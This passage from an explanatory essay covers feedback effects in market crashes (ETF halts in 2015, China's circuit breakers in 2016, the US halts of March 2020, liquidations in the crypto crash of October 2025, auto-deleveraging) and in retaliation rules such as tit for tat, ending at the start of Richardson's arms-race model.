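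Traders quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* said they couldn't price the exchange-traded funds, so they widened the gap between their buying and selling prices. With fewer buyers near the current price, sell orders pushed the prices of many funds far below the value of their holdings and triggered trading halts in those funds too. One financial adviser had placed stop-loss orders 15% below the market, but the clients' funds sold at losses of about 30%.

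Another automatic rule may have weakened arbitrage further. American rules restrict short selling (selling borrowed shares) after a share falls 10% in a day. Arbitrageurs who buy a cheap fund often sell its holdings short. The restriction took effect in more than 2,000 securities that day, but Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, doubted that it contributed to the disorder.

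The missing prices explain only part of the falls. QQQ, a large fund that follows the Nasdaq 100, also dropped well below the value of its holdings, although all the shares it held had opened on time. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) found that funds with the largest surges in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and that funds with the largest drops in waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. They also found that funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that did so least. A plausible reason is that investors sold broad funds to get out of American shares quickly. That would make the first fall largely a common shock, which hit the funds when they had few buyers.

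There is better evidence that halts slowed the recovery. About 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), of the fund company BlackRock, counted 773 halts at the upper limit and 505 at the lower.

Suppose a fund worth $100 has dropped to $70, each reopening starts from the last price, and a 10% rise triggers a new pause. Trading then pauses at $77, $84.70 and $93.17, adding 15 minutes to a recovery that buyers would have completed at once. The actual rules were more complicated, but the affected products averaged 3.2 halts each. Financial Advisor reported that SEC staff found that NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of the funds, allowed only a narrow range of reopening prices, which slowed the rebound and may have caused more halts.

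The market-wide halt, by contrast, was not triggered. It depended on the published S&P 500, which used only prices from each share's home exchange. Until a New York share opened there, the index used that share's closing price from Friday. The index fell no more than 5.2%, while a calculation from live trades showed the same shares down 8%, past the 7% limit that triggers a halt. Stale index prices had also misled arbitrageurs in 1987. It is not clear that the lack of a halt did any harm, because a 15-minute pause would have lasted longer than SPY's entire fall and recovery.

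### China's two limits

China introduced market-wide halts at the start of 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon, triggering a pause. The fall reached 7% less than ten minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, the index hit both limits within half an hour of the opening, reaching the second only a minute or two after the pause ended. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after it had been in force for four trading days.

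The rule clearly did not cause the whole decline. China's market had other reasons to fall that week, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Prices kept falling after the suspension, and the main Shanghai index lost more than a fifth of its value in January. The speed of the last two-percentage-point drop before the suspension still needs explaining, because it came just after a pause that should have brought in buyers.

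Waiting sell orders may account for some of it, but anyone who might need to sell also had a new reason to hurry, because a further 2% fall would lock them in until the next day. Under the density rule, the closure at 7% raised the gain between 5% and 7% by giving investors a reason to put their own selling thresholds in that range.

Something similar happened on American exchanges on 27 October 1997, the first time their market-wide halts took effect. The limits were then fixed point drops in the Dow. The first stopped trading at 2:36 p.m., when the Dow was down 4.5%. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the Dow had lost another 200 points and reached the second limit, which closed the market for the day at a loss of about 7%. The second limit took longer to reach than it did in China. According to the MWCB Working Group, people in the industry believed that the low limits, the threat of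 closure and the small gap between the two limits may have added to the selling.

### Why investors might sell before a halt

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which investors respond to the prospect of a halt as well as to the halt itself. The model has two groups of investors, and the more optimistic group borrows to buy more shares. The optimists can tolerate this debt as long as they can sell quickly when prices fall, but a halt would leave them holding both the debt and the shares. They therefore have to sell shares to reduce their borrowing before a halt, and only the pessimists can buy them.

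Normally, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. At the moment of the halt, it has to equal the pessimists' valuation, because they must be willing to hold the shares the optimists give up. Suppose optimists value a share at $102 and have two-thirds of the wealth, while pessimists value it at $96. The price is $100, and a 7% limit stops trading at $93. Without a halt, bad news would have to lower both valuations by $7 to bring the price to $93. With the halt, news that lowers them by $3 is enough, because the pessimists' valuation falls from $96 to $93.

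In this example the price moves more than twice as far as the news justifies, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.57. The full model also lets wealth change hands as prices move, and the effect grows as the price nears the limit. Volatility therefore rises as the price falls, so the prospect of a halt makes one more likely, which economists call the magnet effect. Chen and colleagues report that market data support the model's predictions, including a surge in trading near the limit.

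The effect of a trading halt on investors' welfare depends on why they trade, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). A halt hurts people who need the market to share risks, but it can help if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

The basic model fits China's closure better than it fits a short pause. In the model, a halt lasts until the end of the trading period, so a borrower cannot adjust for the rest of the day. A 15-minute pause leaves the same borrower exposed for much less time, so the incentive to sell early should be weaker.

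### The American halts of March 2020

The 7% limit first halted the market in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and did so four times in eight trading days. The table uses the MWCB Working Group's figures for the S&P 500.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12.0% |
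| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The working group, in which exchanges took advice from large trading and investment firms, found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It reasoned that prices settled at levels unrelated to either limit. After each halt, prices continued below the 7% limit but never reached 13%, and on 11 March the index fell 6.1% and then rose again without reaching the first limit. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% limit, which the market has never approached under the current rules.

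The evidence against a strong magnet effect at the second limit is fairly good. On 16 March the index came within one percentage point of the 13% limit, and a strong effect should have pushed it all the way there. The argument about the first limit is weaker, because price movements after a halt cannot show whether the prospect of the halt sped up the fall beforehand. On three of the four days the market hit the 7% limit within six minutes of opening, after futures had reached their own 5% limit overnight. Most of the selling pressure had built up before investors could react to an approaching halt in shares. Prices approached the limit slowly only on 18 March, when they took about two hours to reach it.

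Other researchers disagree about the final minutes before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought the falls appeared to accelerate towards the threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, examined detailed trading records and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trades in that period, the opposite of what a magnet effect would produce. The exchanges have an interest in defending their own safeguard, but the federation's test does at least cover the right period.

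Accounts also differ somewhat on what happened after trading resumed. The working group found that the volatility of quotes soon subsided, and concluded that the halts had calmed the market. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening. But it also finds more buying of the hardest-hit shares, which is the rise in b that a halt is supposed to produce. March 2020 is therefore reasonable evidence that a short halt with a distant second limit can work, but it hardly tests the model's all-day closure. The market was also reacting to real and very bad news, so a halt could not be expected to reverse the fall.

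### Coverage, spacing, length and reopening

A halt that covers only some of a set of linked markets can shift selling to the others or leave them without reliable prices. In 2010 orders for Procter & Gamble moved to other exchanges, and in 2015 missing share prices disrupted trading in the funds. Coverage was still not fully automatic in March 2020, because the Chicago futures exchange did not receive the electronic halt messages. Its staff stopped trading by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and roughly 4,400 contracts traded during these delays over the four days.

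If limits are close together, the market can fall from one to the next, but if they are set too high, a large fall may not trigger a halt. The first and second limits were 2 percentage points apart in China and less than 3 apart in the United States on the day of the 1997 halt, and both markets fell from the first to the second. In 1998 American exchanges moved their limits to 10%, 20% and 30%. The Dow then fell about 9% in the flash crash of 2010 without triggering a market-wide halt. The current limits of 7%, 13% and 20% are a compromise between the closer limits of 1997 and the higher ones of 1998.

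The best length for a halt is less certain. The first American halts, introduced in 1988, were set at one or two hours, and exchanges have since shortened them to 15 minutes. A shorter halt gives investors less reason to sell beforehand, but it also gives buyers less time to arrive. Exchanges could also tie halts to volatility instead of a fixed price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a mathematical model that this weakens the magnet effect, presumably because investors can't see a particular price at which they will be locked in.

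Exchanges responded most directly to August 2015 by changing their reopening rules. The reforms in NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* included a wider range of reopening prices and longer halts when buy and sell orders remained far out of balance. By March 2020, two of the exchanges that list funds extended a halt if the auction price fell outside the permitted range, but Nasdaq did not. Funds without this extension were more likely to pause again within 5 or 30 minutes. The exchanges list different funds, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extension, but it supports the diagnosis from 2015. Nasdaq later adopted the extension. The futures exchange also agreed to reopen five minutes before the share market, so that traders have a current price to work from.

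Single-security halts have since become more common. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 10,763 pauses in 2025, up from 8,787 in 2024, with a median of 37 a day. When a quote reached the edge of its price band, a pause followed only about 11% of the time. The committee saw no need to recalibrate the bands, but its counts are not enough to determine whether the pauses calmed trading, because they include no comparison with similar price moves that were not interrupted.

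In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (2025), Wang, Kim and colleagues examined how the halts affected price discovery and volatility on the two days in January 2016, and spillovers between the linked markets for the two classes of mainland shares. They judged the halts a failure.

American exchanges plan to begin overnight trading in December 2026. The current bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., so in May the committee was preparing to propose new ones for 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m.

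## Forced liquidations in the crypto crash of October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges trade at all hours and lack the automatic halts of American stock markets. Their main safeguard is forced liquidation, which automatically closes a position held with borrowed money when its collateral falls below a set level. This protects the exchange from unpaid losses, but in a falling market it also adds to the selling. On 10 October 2025, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions in about a day, the largest total on record. One exchange, Hyperliquid, publishes every forced sale, which let researchers measure the feedback gain much more directly than they could for the crashes of 1987 or 2010.

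### One position at ten to one

Most crypto derivatives trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin such as Bitcoin but never expire. Each contract has a long side, which profits when the price rises, and a short side, which profits when it falls. If the contract becomes more expensive than the coin, the longs pay the shorts a regular fee called the funding rate, and if it becomes cheaper, the shorts pay the longs. These payments keep the two prices close.

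Traders deposit collateral, called margin, and take positions many times larger than that collateral. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026) puts the highest leverage on crypto exchanges at 125 to one, compared with 10 or 15 to one for index futures in Chicago.

Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 and buys $10,000 of Bitcoin contracts, which is leverage of ten to one. Every 1% fall in the price costs the trader $100. The table adapts an example from Chitra in which the exchange liquidates the position after a 9% fall.

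| Fall in price | Value of the position | Margin left | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10,000 | $1,000 | The trader opens the position |
| 9% | $9,100 | $100 | The exchange starts selling the position |
| About 9.3% | $9,066 | $66 | A backstop fund takes over what remains unsold |
| 10% | $9,000 | $0 | The trader's deposit is gone |
| 12% | $8,800 | −$200 | The loss exceeds the deposit |

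The backstop threshold follows Hyperliquid's rule, under which a fund run by the exchange takes over any position whose margin drops below two-thirds of the required minimum (OtterSec, *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*).

If the exchange sells the position after a fall of between 9% and 10%, some margin is left over, and the exchange may add it to an insurance fund. If the price drops 12% before the exchange can sell, the trader on the short side has gained $1,200, but the losing trader deposited only $1,000. The insurance fund normally pays the $200 difference.

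When such funds run out, the exchange uses automatic deleveraging (ADL), which closes profitable positions on the other side of the market. In the example, the exchange could close the short position as if the price had fallen only 10%. The short trader would then receive $1,000 instead of $1,200, leaving no shortfall.

A forced liquidation affects the price in the same way as a stop-loss order, but the exchange sets the threshold. Leverage determines how close that threshold is. A 10% fall uses up the deposit at ten-to-one leverage, while a 0.8% fall is enough at 125 to one. When many traders use high leverage, many thresholds are therefore just below the current price.

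### The tariff announcement and the crash

Leverage had been building before the crash. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reports that funding rates rose from about 10% a year to nearly 30% by 6 October, which meant traders were paying heavily to hold long positions. On Friday 10 October, Bitcoin was already slipping from a high of $122,574. White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* reports that President Trump posted a new tariff threat at 4:50 p.m. in New York, or 20:50 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Bloomberg's *Trump Tariffs Upend Crypto Market, Trigger Record Liquidations* (2025) reports that he threatened an additional 100% tariff on China and export controls on software. Traditional markets had closed for the weekend by then.

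The data company Amberdata counted $6.93 billion of forced liquidations in the next 40 minutes, including $3.2 billion in one minute at 21:15 UTC. Its count reached $9.89 billion by 03:00. The better-known figure of more than $19 billion, which Weiss and Schwartz (2026) give in *Fortune*, is about twice as large. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the discrepancy because Binance, the largest exchange, no longer publishes records of individual liquidations. By the end of the crash, Bitcoin had fallen 14.5% to $104,782, according to CoinGecko, and some smaller coins had fallen much further.

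Buyers withdrew, as they had in the 2010 flash crash. FTI Consulting says the value of orders waiting near the current Bitcoin price shrank by more than 90% on important exchanges. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) estimates that the effective number of participants supplying waiting orders for an average coin fell from 8.7 at 18:00 to 2.8 at 21:00. Some sales on Binance filled forgotten buy orders, a few of them from 2019, at prices as unrealistic as the one-cent placeholders in 2010.

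### Collateral valued at the exchange's own prices

Exchanges also have to value the collateral, which is often another cryptocurrency. Binance accepted USDe, a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth $1. According to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*, USDe fell to $0.65 on Binance but barely moved elsewhere. Binance valued USDe at its price on Binance's own market, so traders who had deposited it lost margin even if their positions had not changed in value.

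If the $1,000 in the earlier example had been in USDe, a price of $0.65 would have reduced it to $650. The exchange would then have started selling after a 5.5% fall in Bitcoin instead of a 9% fall. If the exchange also sold the USDe on its own market, the token's price would fall further and other accounts would lose margin too. The price of the collateral is then a second shared signal, alongside the price of Bitcoin.

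Binance denies that collateral pricing caused the crash. Its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025) puts the lowest prices at 21:20 to 21:21 UTC and the severe falls in USDe and two similar tokens after 21:36. If these times are correct, collateral pricing caused further liquidations after the worst of the crash but did not cause the low point. Binance has an interest in this account, and "severe" does not rule out smaller falls earlier. Binance paid about $283 million to affected users and then offered another $300 million to traders who had suffered forced liquidations, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

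The price of USDe could differ so much between exchanges because arbitrage had broken down. Oramas (2025) reports in *Binance Pays $283M to Users After Temporary Depeg* that overloaded systems at Binance kept market makers out and hindered trading between exchanges. Binance has since started valuing wrapped tokens, which represent a claim on another coin, at the rate at which holders can convert them, so a brief panic in its own market should no longer reduce their value as collateral.

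### Measuring the gain on Hyperliquid

Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used Hyperliquid's public records to estimate both factors in the threshold-density rule. Let k be the fraction by which the price falls for each dollar of forced sales, and D the dollars of forced sales that a fall triggers, per unit of relative price change. The gain is

g = k × D.

Garcia Seuma estimated k by comparing price changes with forced sales in the same period. D is total forced sales divided by the size of the price fall. The table restates the results for convenient amounts and covers only sales that reached the order book, the exchange's list of waiting orders.

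| Period (UTC) | Price fall per $1 million of forced sales | Forced sales per 1% price fall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | 0.010% | $3.1 million | 0.03 |
| 10 October, 00:00–18:00 | 0.006% | $4.1 million | 0.03 |
| 18:00–20:50 | 0.010% | $9.8 million | 0.10 |
| 20:50–21:20 | 0.003% | $58.7 million | 0.20 |
| 21:20–22:10 | 0.021% | $6.8 million | 0.14 |
| 22:10–24:00 | 0.238% | $0.1 million | 0.03 |

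In the half-hour after the announcement, each 1% fall in the price triggered $58.7 million of forced sales, which lowered the price by about another 0.2%. By the formula for the total response, a gain of 0.2 makes a fall only 1.25 times as large as it would otherwise be. A self-sustaining chain needs a gain of 1, far more than this, so the forced selling would have faded almost at once unless something else kept pushing the price down. On these figures, about four-fifths of the fall in that half-hour came from other causes, such as traders reacting to the news and sales on other exchanges.

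The timing also fits a large shock better than a slow chain reaction. About 88% of the forced selling after 20:50 took place within 30 minutes, and 96.5% within an hour. This is weaker evidence against a fast chain reaction, because programs that respond within seconds could also complete one in 30 minutes.

The same problem affects a second estimate. Garcia Seuma treated the $644 million of forced sales in the first half-hour as the initial shock and compared it with the total of $733 million over the following 15.7 hours. The ratio is 1.14, which implies a gain of about 0.12. But the shock includes any sale triggered by another forced sale during the first half-hour, so this method would miss a fast chain entirely.

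The main estimate does not have this flaw, but its value of k is open to doubt. For the critical half-hour, k is only a third of its level on the previous day, although waiting orders were disappearing, which should have raised it. Garcia Seuma also measured price impact from the prices quoted on Hyperliquid and found that it averaged 3 to 9 times its normal level during the crash. Large volumes tend to move prices less per dollar than small ones, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Still, the gain would have been about 0.6 with the previous day's k and about 1.2 with the k of the next 50 minutes.

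A third method, related to the Hawkes models that Filimonov and Sornette used, gave readings of about 0.56 in calm conditions and 0.28 in the half-hour after the announcement. A growing chain of liquidations should have raised the reading. Garcia Seuma treats only the direction of the change as informative, because ordinary clustering of trades inflates the readings. All three methods use the same records, so an error there could affect all of them.

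Together, these results make a long self-sustaining chain on Hyperliquid unlikely. They do not rule out a gain above 1 for a minute or two, because every figure is an average over a longer period.

### Sales that never reached the order book

The gain was low partly because the backstop fund took more than 63% of the forced selling after 20:50. In the worst minute, 21:19 UTC, Hyperliquid forcibly closed $641 million of positions. The fund took $576 million of this, and $64 million reached the order book. A position that passes to the fund does not use up waiting buy orders, so it does not directly lower the price or push other traders past their thresholds.

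If all the forced sales had reached the order book with the same effect per dollar, the gain in the first half-hour would have been about 0.5 instead of 0.2. The effect per dollar might well have been larger, though, with so few buyers. Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a fund had a higher gain, which researchers could check if those exchanges released their records.

The fund could not hold everything it took over. Hyperliquid went through 16 rounds of autodeleveraging (ADL) between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC, according to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026). These rounds closed short positions against the failed long ones, again without selling in the order book.

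### Loops between exchanges

The measurement's main limitation is that it covers only one exchange. Arbitrage carries a price fall from Hyperliquid to Binance and other exchanges, where it can trigger liquidations that lower the price on Hyperliquid again. Suppose five equal exchanges have the same thresholds and a sale on any of them lowers the price on all. If a dollar of forced sales on one exchange triggers 20 cents of further sales there, it also triggers 20 cents on each of the other four. The gain is then 0.2 within each exchange but 1 for the whole market. Garcia Seuma acknowledges that such loops remain unmeasured. The work is also a single-author preprint about one crash, so it needs independent replication.

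FTI Consulting and Bloomberg put more weight on feedback, though neither estimates the gain. FTI describes a "margin-driven liquidation spiral" and blames the combination of high leverage, ADL and collateral pricing. Bloomberg reports that falling prices led to liquidations, which pushed prices down further. FTI's description is still compatible with a low gain on Hyperliquid, since much of its evidence concerns Binance and the market as a whole. Binance says that forced liquidations were a small share of its trading volume and that general market conditions drove the crash. The investment firm Galaxy considers the episode "not necessarily indicative of systemic overleverage".

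Trading programs could also have formed a feedback loop. In *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure*, Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk (2026) ran two simulated programs on Binance data from the crash. One predicted price moves mainly from the imbalance between waiting buy and sell orders. It bet on a fall, held the position for about 20 seconds instead of its usual one or two, and made a large profit. The other acted as a market maker, kept buying as the price fell, and lost heavily. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk warn that if many traders used the first program, their sales would worsen the imbalance and trigger more selling. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show that it happened, because simulated trades cannot move recorded prices.

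### Early-warning signals before seven crashes

As a market slowly approaches a critical point, successive readings should become more alike and the swings should widen. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, looked for these signs before seven crypto crashes between 2022 and 2025, using data on Binance's Bitcoin contracts. Such results can depend on how the analyst smooths the data and how far back the test begins, so Garcia Seuma repeated each test with 39 combinations of settings.

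The table shows the percentage of combinations in which the similarity between successive readings rose significantly before the crash. Open interest is the total value of outstanding contracts. Order flow is the ratio of buying to selling by traders who accept the best available price.

| Crash | Price | Open interest | Order flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022, collapse of the Terra stablecoin | 67% | 38% | no data |
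| November 2022, failure of the exchange FTX | 67% | 54% | 26% |
| August 2024, unwinding of loans in yen | 72% | 8% | 3% |
| December 2024, fall in leveraged positions | 79% | 26% | 13% |
| February 2025, tariff announcement | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| April 2025, tariff announcement | 85% | 21% | 0% |
| October 2025, tariff announcement | 10% | 59% | 74% |

Order flow gave warning of the October 2025 crash and price did not, but the reverse was true in August 2024. No measure worked in all seven cases. Price swings widened before nearly every crash, but they often widen in ordinary markets too, so their width was no better a guide.

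Garcia Seuma suggests that the price showed no warning signal in February and October 2025 because the news arrived within minutes, too fast for a gradual approach to develop. A sudden push also prevents early warning in Granovetter's crowd model when thresholds follow a bell curve. The explanation is reasonable but tentative, because it rests on two exceptions out of seven cases, and the price did show a warning signal before the tariff crash of April 2025. Garcia Seuma thinks traders had anticipated that policy date.

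In all six crashes with suitable data, the swings in order flow became smaller beforehand, whereas the theory of critical points predicts that they grow. Garcia Seuma compared these crashes with 300 ordinary moments and found that the pattern across the group was unlikely to be due to chance. However, two of the six crashes were not unusual individually, so an exchange could not rely on this pattern as an alarm.

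Garcia Seuma also tested whether the gain before a crash predicts how much forced selling amplifies the fall. The simple formula implies that amplification should be greater when the estimated gain is higher, but the tests found no such relationship, though they would very probably have detected one. One reason is that k and D tended to move in opposite directions before the crashes. Thresholds were densest when the market could absorb sales easily, so the product of k and D changed little. This pattern offers no protection once buyers leave and the thresholds remain. The formula may still describe a chain of liquidations that is under way, but the product of k and D measured before a crash is a poor forecast of amplification.

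### What automatic deleveraging cannot achieve together

Auto-deleveraging (ADL) can stop forced sales from lowering the price, but somebody must give up a position or a profit. Chitra proves that no ADL rule can fully keep the exchange solvent, protect its future revenue and treat traders fairly at the same time. Taking money from the traders with the largest profits restores solvency quickly but drives away customers who pay large fees. If the exchange leaves those profits alone, it must bear the loss itself or take the money from others.

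The conflict gets worse as an exchange adds positions. Under Chitra's assumptions, the total shortfall in a crash grows in proportion to the number of positions, n, while the largest single profit grows more slowly. If that profit grows with the logarithm of n, going from 1,000 to 100,000 positions multiplies the shortfall by 100 but the largest profit by only about 1.7. The most successful trader therefore can't count on keeping any fixed share of the profit as the exchange grows.

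Most exchanges rank traders by percentage profit multiplied by leverage, and close positions in that order until they have closed enough. Suppose an exchange needs $1 million, and the next two traders in the queue have profits of $1 million each. The exchange takes the full amount from the first trader, whereas a proportional rule would take $500,000 from each. Chitra shows that only the proportional rule meets three fairness conditions: a larger profit stays larger afterwards, doubling every amount changes nobody's relative loss, and traders gain nothing by splitting their positions among several accounts.

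*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different rule, designed to minimize the risk of further losses to the exchange. For a single coin, the exchange would reduce the most highly leveraged positions first. If three accounts have leverage of 20, 10 and 5, the exchange reduces the first until its leverage reaches 10, then reduces the first two together. A cautious trader may lose nothing under this rule, but would lose the same share of profit as a reckless one under the proportional rule. On 10 October, Hyperliquid tended to close the affected accounts completely, with little regard to leverage.

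Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid had a shortfall of about $100 million and took $45 million to $52 million more of traders' profits than it needed to cover it. An earlier version of Chitra's paper counted traders' deposits as well as their profits, which produced the much larger figure in Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report*. Jeff Yan, Hyperliquid's co-founder, disputed Chitra's description of how ADL relates to the exchange's insurance fund, but did not directly answer the claim that ADL had been inefficient. He had argued after the crash that ADL made users hundreds of millions of dollars by closing profitable short positions at favourable prices.

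Campbell and colleagues cite work by Jia and others that supports Yan on one point. Many of the closed short positions turned out to be profitable exits, because the exchange closed them near the lowest prices and the market then rose. But the exchange could not have known that prices would recover, and if they had kept falling, the same traders would have missed further gains.

The harm was more immediate for traders who held short positions as a hedge. A fund that owns $1 million of one coin and is short $1 million of contracts on a similar one loses almost nothing when prices fall generally. If ADL closes the short position, the fund is fully exposed to the next fall. The law firm Seward & Kissel warns that this could lead to the forced liquidation of the rest of the portfolio, in which case ADL would have kept one set of forced sales out of the order book but caused another.

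## Retaliation rules that answer each other's errors

A crypto exchange closes a losing position to protect itself, whereas a state retaliates against an opponent, who may respond in turn. A retaliation rule specifies in advance which of an opponent's acts to answer and how strongly. When both sides have such rules, each responds to the other's replies, so a mistake by either can start a series of retaliations that neither wanted.

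### Tit for tat and a single mistake

The standard model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player 0. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does. But over many rounds, players can reward cooperation and punish defection.

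Tit for tat is the simplest of these retaliation rules. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It became famous by winning computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, although, as *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* points out, it cannot outscore its opponent in any match.

Suppose A and B both play tit for tat, and A defects by mistake in round 2.

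| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cooperates | defects (mistake) | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| B | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects | cooperates |

Each defection triggers exactly one more, so the gain is 1 and the chain continues until a player makes another mistake. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperation, but if the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both then defect every round.

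To find the long-run result, let e be the probability that a move comes out the opposite of what the rule requires. If B cooperated in the last round with probability c, A cooperates in this one with probability

c′ = (1 − e)c + e(1 − c) = e + (1 − 2e)c.

The chance of cooperation, c, stops changing when c′ = c, which gives c = 1/2 however small the error rate e is. A lower error rate only slows the decline. With e at 1%, the chance of cooperation falls from 100% to 75% after 34 rounds, and with e at 0.1% the same drop takes about 346. In the long run each player averages 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who choose at random, as *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes.

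This result assumes that mistakes are symmetric, so that a player is as likely to cooperate by accident as to defect by accident. Accidental attacks seem more likely than accidental restraint. If mistakes only turn cooperation into defection, c′ is (1 − e)c, and cooperation eventually disappears.

*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds a similar fragility in populations whose strategies evolve. When players follow fixed rules that depend only on the opponent's last move, any error rate above zero removes the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation. If the rules also depend on the player's own last move, the advantage survives at low error rates.

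### What more forgiving rules give up

Several other rules handle mistakes differently.

| Rule | When it defects | Effect of one mistaken defection | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | After any defection | The players alternate defections | Recovery without a second mistake |
| Grim trigger | Always, after the first defection | Both defect for ever | Any recovery |
| Generous tit for tat | After most defections, chosen at random | A short series of defections | Certain punishment |
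| Contrite tit for tat | After a defection that it did not provoke | One act of punishment | Protection against misreadings |
| Tit for two tats | After two defections in a row | No further defections | Punishment of isolated defections |

Grim trigger makes the strongest threat. If each player makes mistakes 1% of the time, though, cooperation lasts only about 50 rounds on average.

Generous tit for tat forgives each defection with some probability q, so its gain is 1 − q. If q is too high, players score more by defecting. A player who defects once gains 2 points immediately, by scoring 5 instead of 3, but with probability 1 − q loses 3 points in the next round, by scoring 0 instead of 3. Defecting lowers the player's expected score only if 3(1 − q) is greater than 2, so q must be below 1/3. At that limit, one mistake leads to about three defections in total, and players with a 1% error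 rate cooperate about 97% of the time. With these payoffs, the gain must therefore be above 2/3 to deter defection and below 1 for players to recover from mistakes.

Players using contrite tit for tat keep track of who is at fault. A player who defects by mistake accepts one punishment without retaliating, and both then cooperate again. This works only if the players agree about what happened. If B wrongly believes that A defected, B punishes A, who sees the punishment as unprovoked and retaliates. B sees that retaliation as unprovoked too, and the players alternate defections as in ordinary tit for tat. A false alarm is an error of this kind, because the side that receives it believes its reply is justified.

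*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes tit for two tats as much more forgiving than tit for tat but still resistant to exploitation, which is true against an opponent who always defects but not against one who defects every other round. The second opponent never triggers retaliation and averages 4 points a round, while the player using tit for two tats averages 1.5.

Another approach is to count defections and retaliate only when there are too many to be accidents. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) introduces such a rule for players who know the error rate. If a player has cooperated 100 times and errors occur 5% of the time, about 5 of the opponent's replies should be accidental defections. A player following the rule keeps cooperating unless the count is at least two standard deviations above the expected number,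 which here means 10 or more defections. An opponent who understood the rule could deliberately defect a few times without triggering retaliation, but that may do less harm than a long exchange of punishments.

People also respond badly to strict reciprocity when there are errors. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, reports experiments in which accidental errors reduced cooperation with a partner who played tit for tat. They recommend generosity as a remedy.

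### Thresholds and the size of replies

In the prisoner's dilemma all defections are the same size, but real acts of retaliation vary in size, and states ignore some provocations. Suppose state A retaliates against any act of size 2 or more, and state B against any act of size 4 or more. Each retaliates with 1.5 times the size of the act it saw.

If B commits an act of size 2, A replies with 3, which is below B's threshold of 4, and the exchange ends. If B commits an act of size 3, A replies with 4.5, B with 6.75 and A with 10.1, and the replies keep growing. The tipping point is an act of size 4/1.5, or about 2.67. B's rule alone doesn't determine it, because it also depends on how strongly A replies. A small misreading can also start an escalation. If B commits an act of size 2.5 and A reads it as 2.7, A replies with 4.05 and the replies keep growing.

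If both sides reply at 0.8 times what they saw, an act of size 6 against A leads to replies of 4.8 from A, 3.84 from B and 3.07 from A. B then stops responding because the last reply is below its threshold. Higher thresholds would end this exchange sooner, but they cannot stop an exchange in which the replies are already above the thresholds and growing.

Two sides can also escalate even when each intends to hit back less hard than it was hit. If both aim to reply with 0.8 times the force used against them but overestimate that force by 30%, the actual ratio is 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, and each reply is 4% larger than the last. When the ratios differ, their product determines whether the exchange grows or shrinks, as with the two textbook sellers on Amazon. If A replies at 2 times and B at 0.4 times, the product is 0.8 and the exchange shrinks over each full round.

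*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) quotes Paul Nitze, a senior American defence official, on a nuclear exchange in which each side responds with twice as many weapons as the other just used, a ratio of 2. If one side used three weapons, the other might use six, and the first would then use twelve. Nitze expected one side to abandon this sequence at some point and launch an all-out first strike. A runaway exchange may therefore reach its worst outcome much sooner than it would by doubling alone.

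### Richardson's arms race

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races with similar reasoning. Let x and y be the arms levels of two countries. Their rates of change are

dx/dt = ky − ax + u

dy/dt = lx − by + v.

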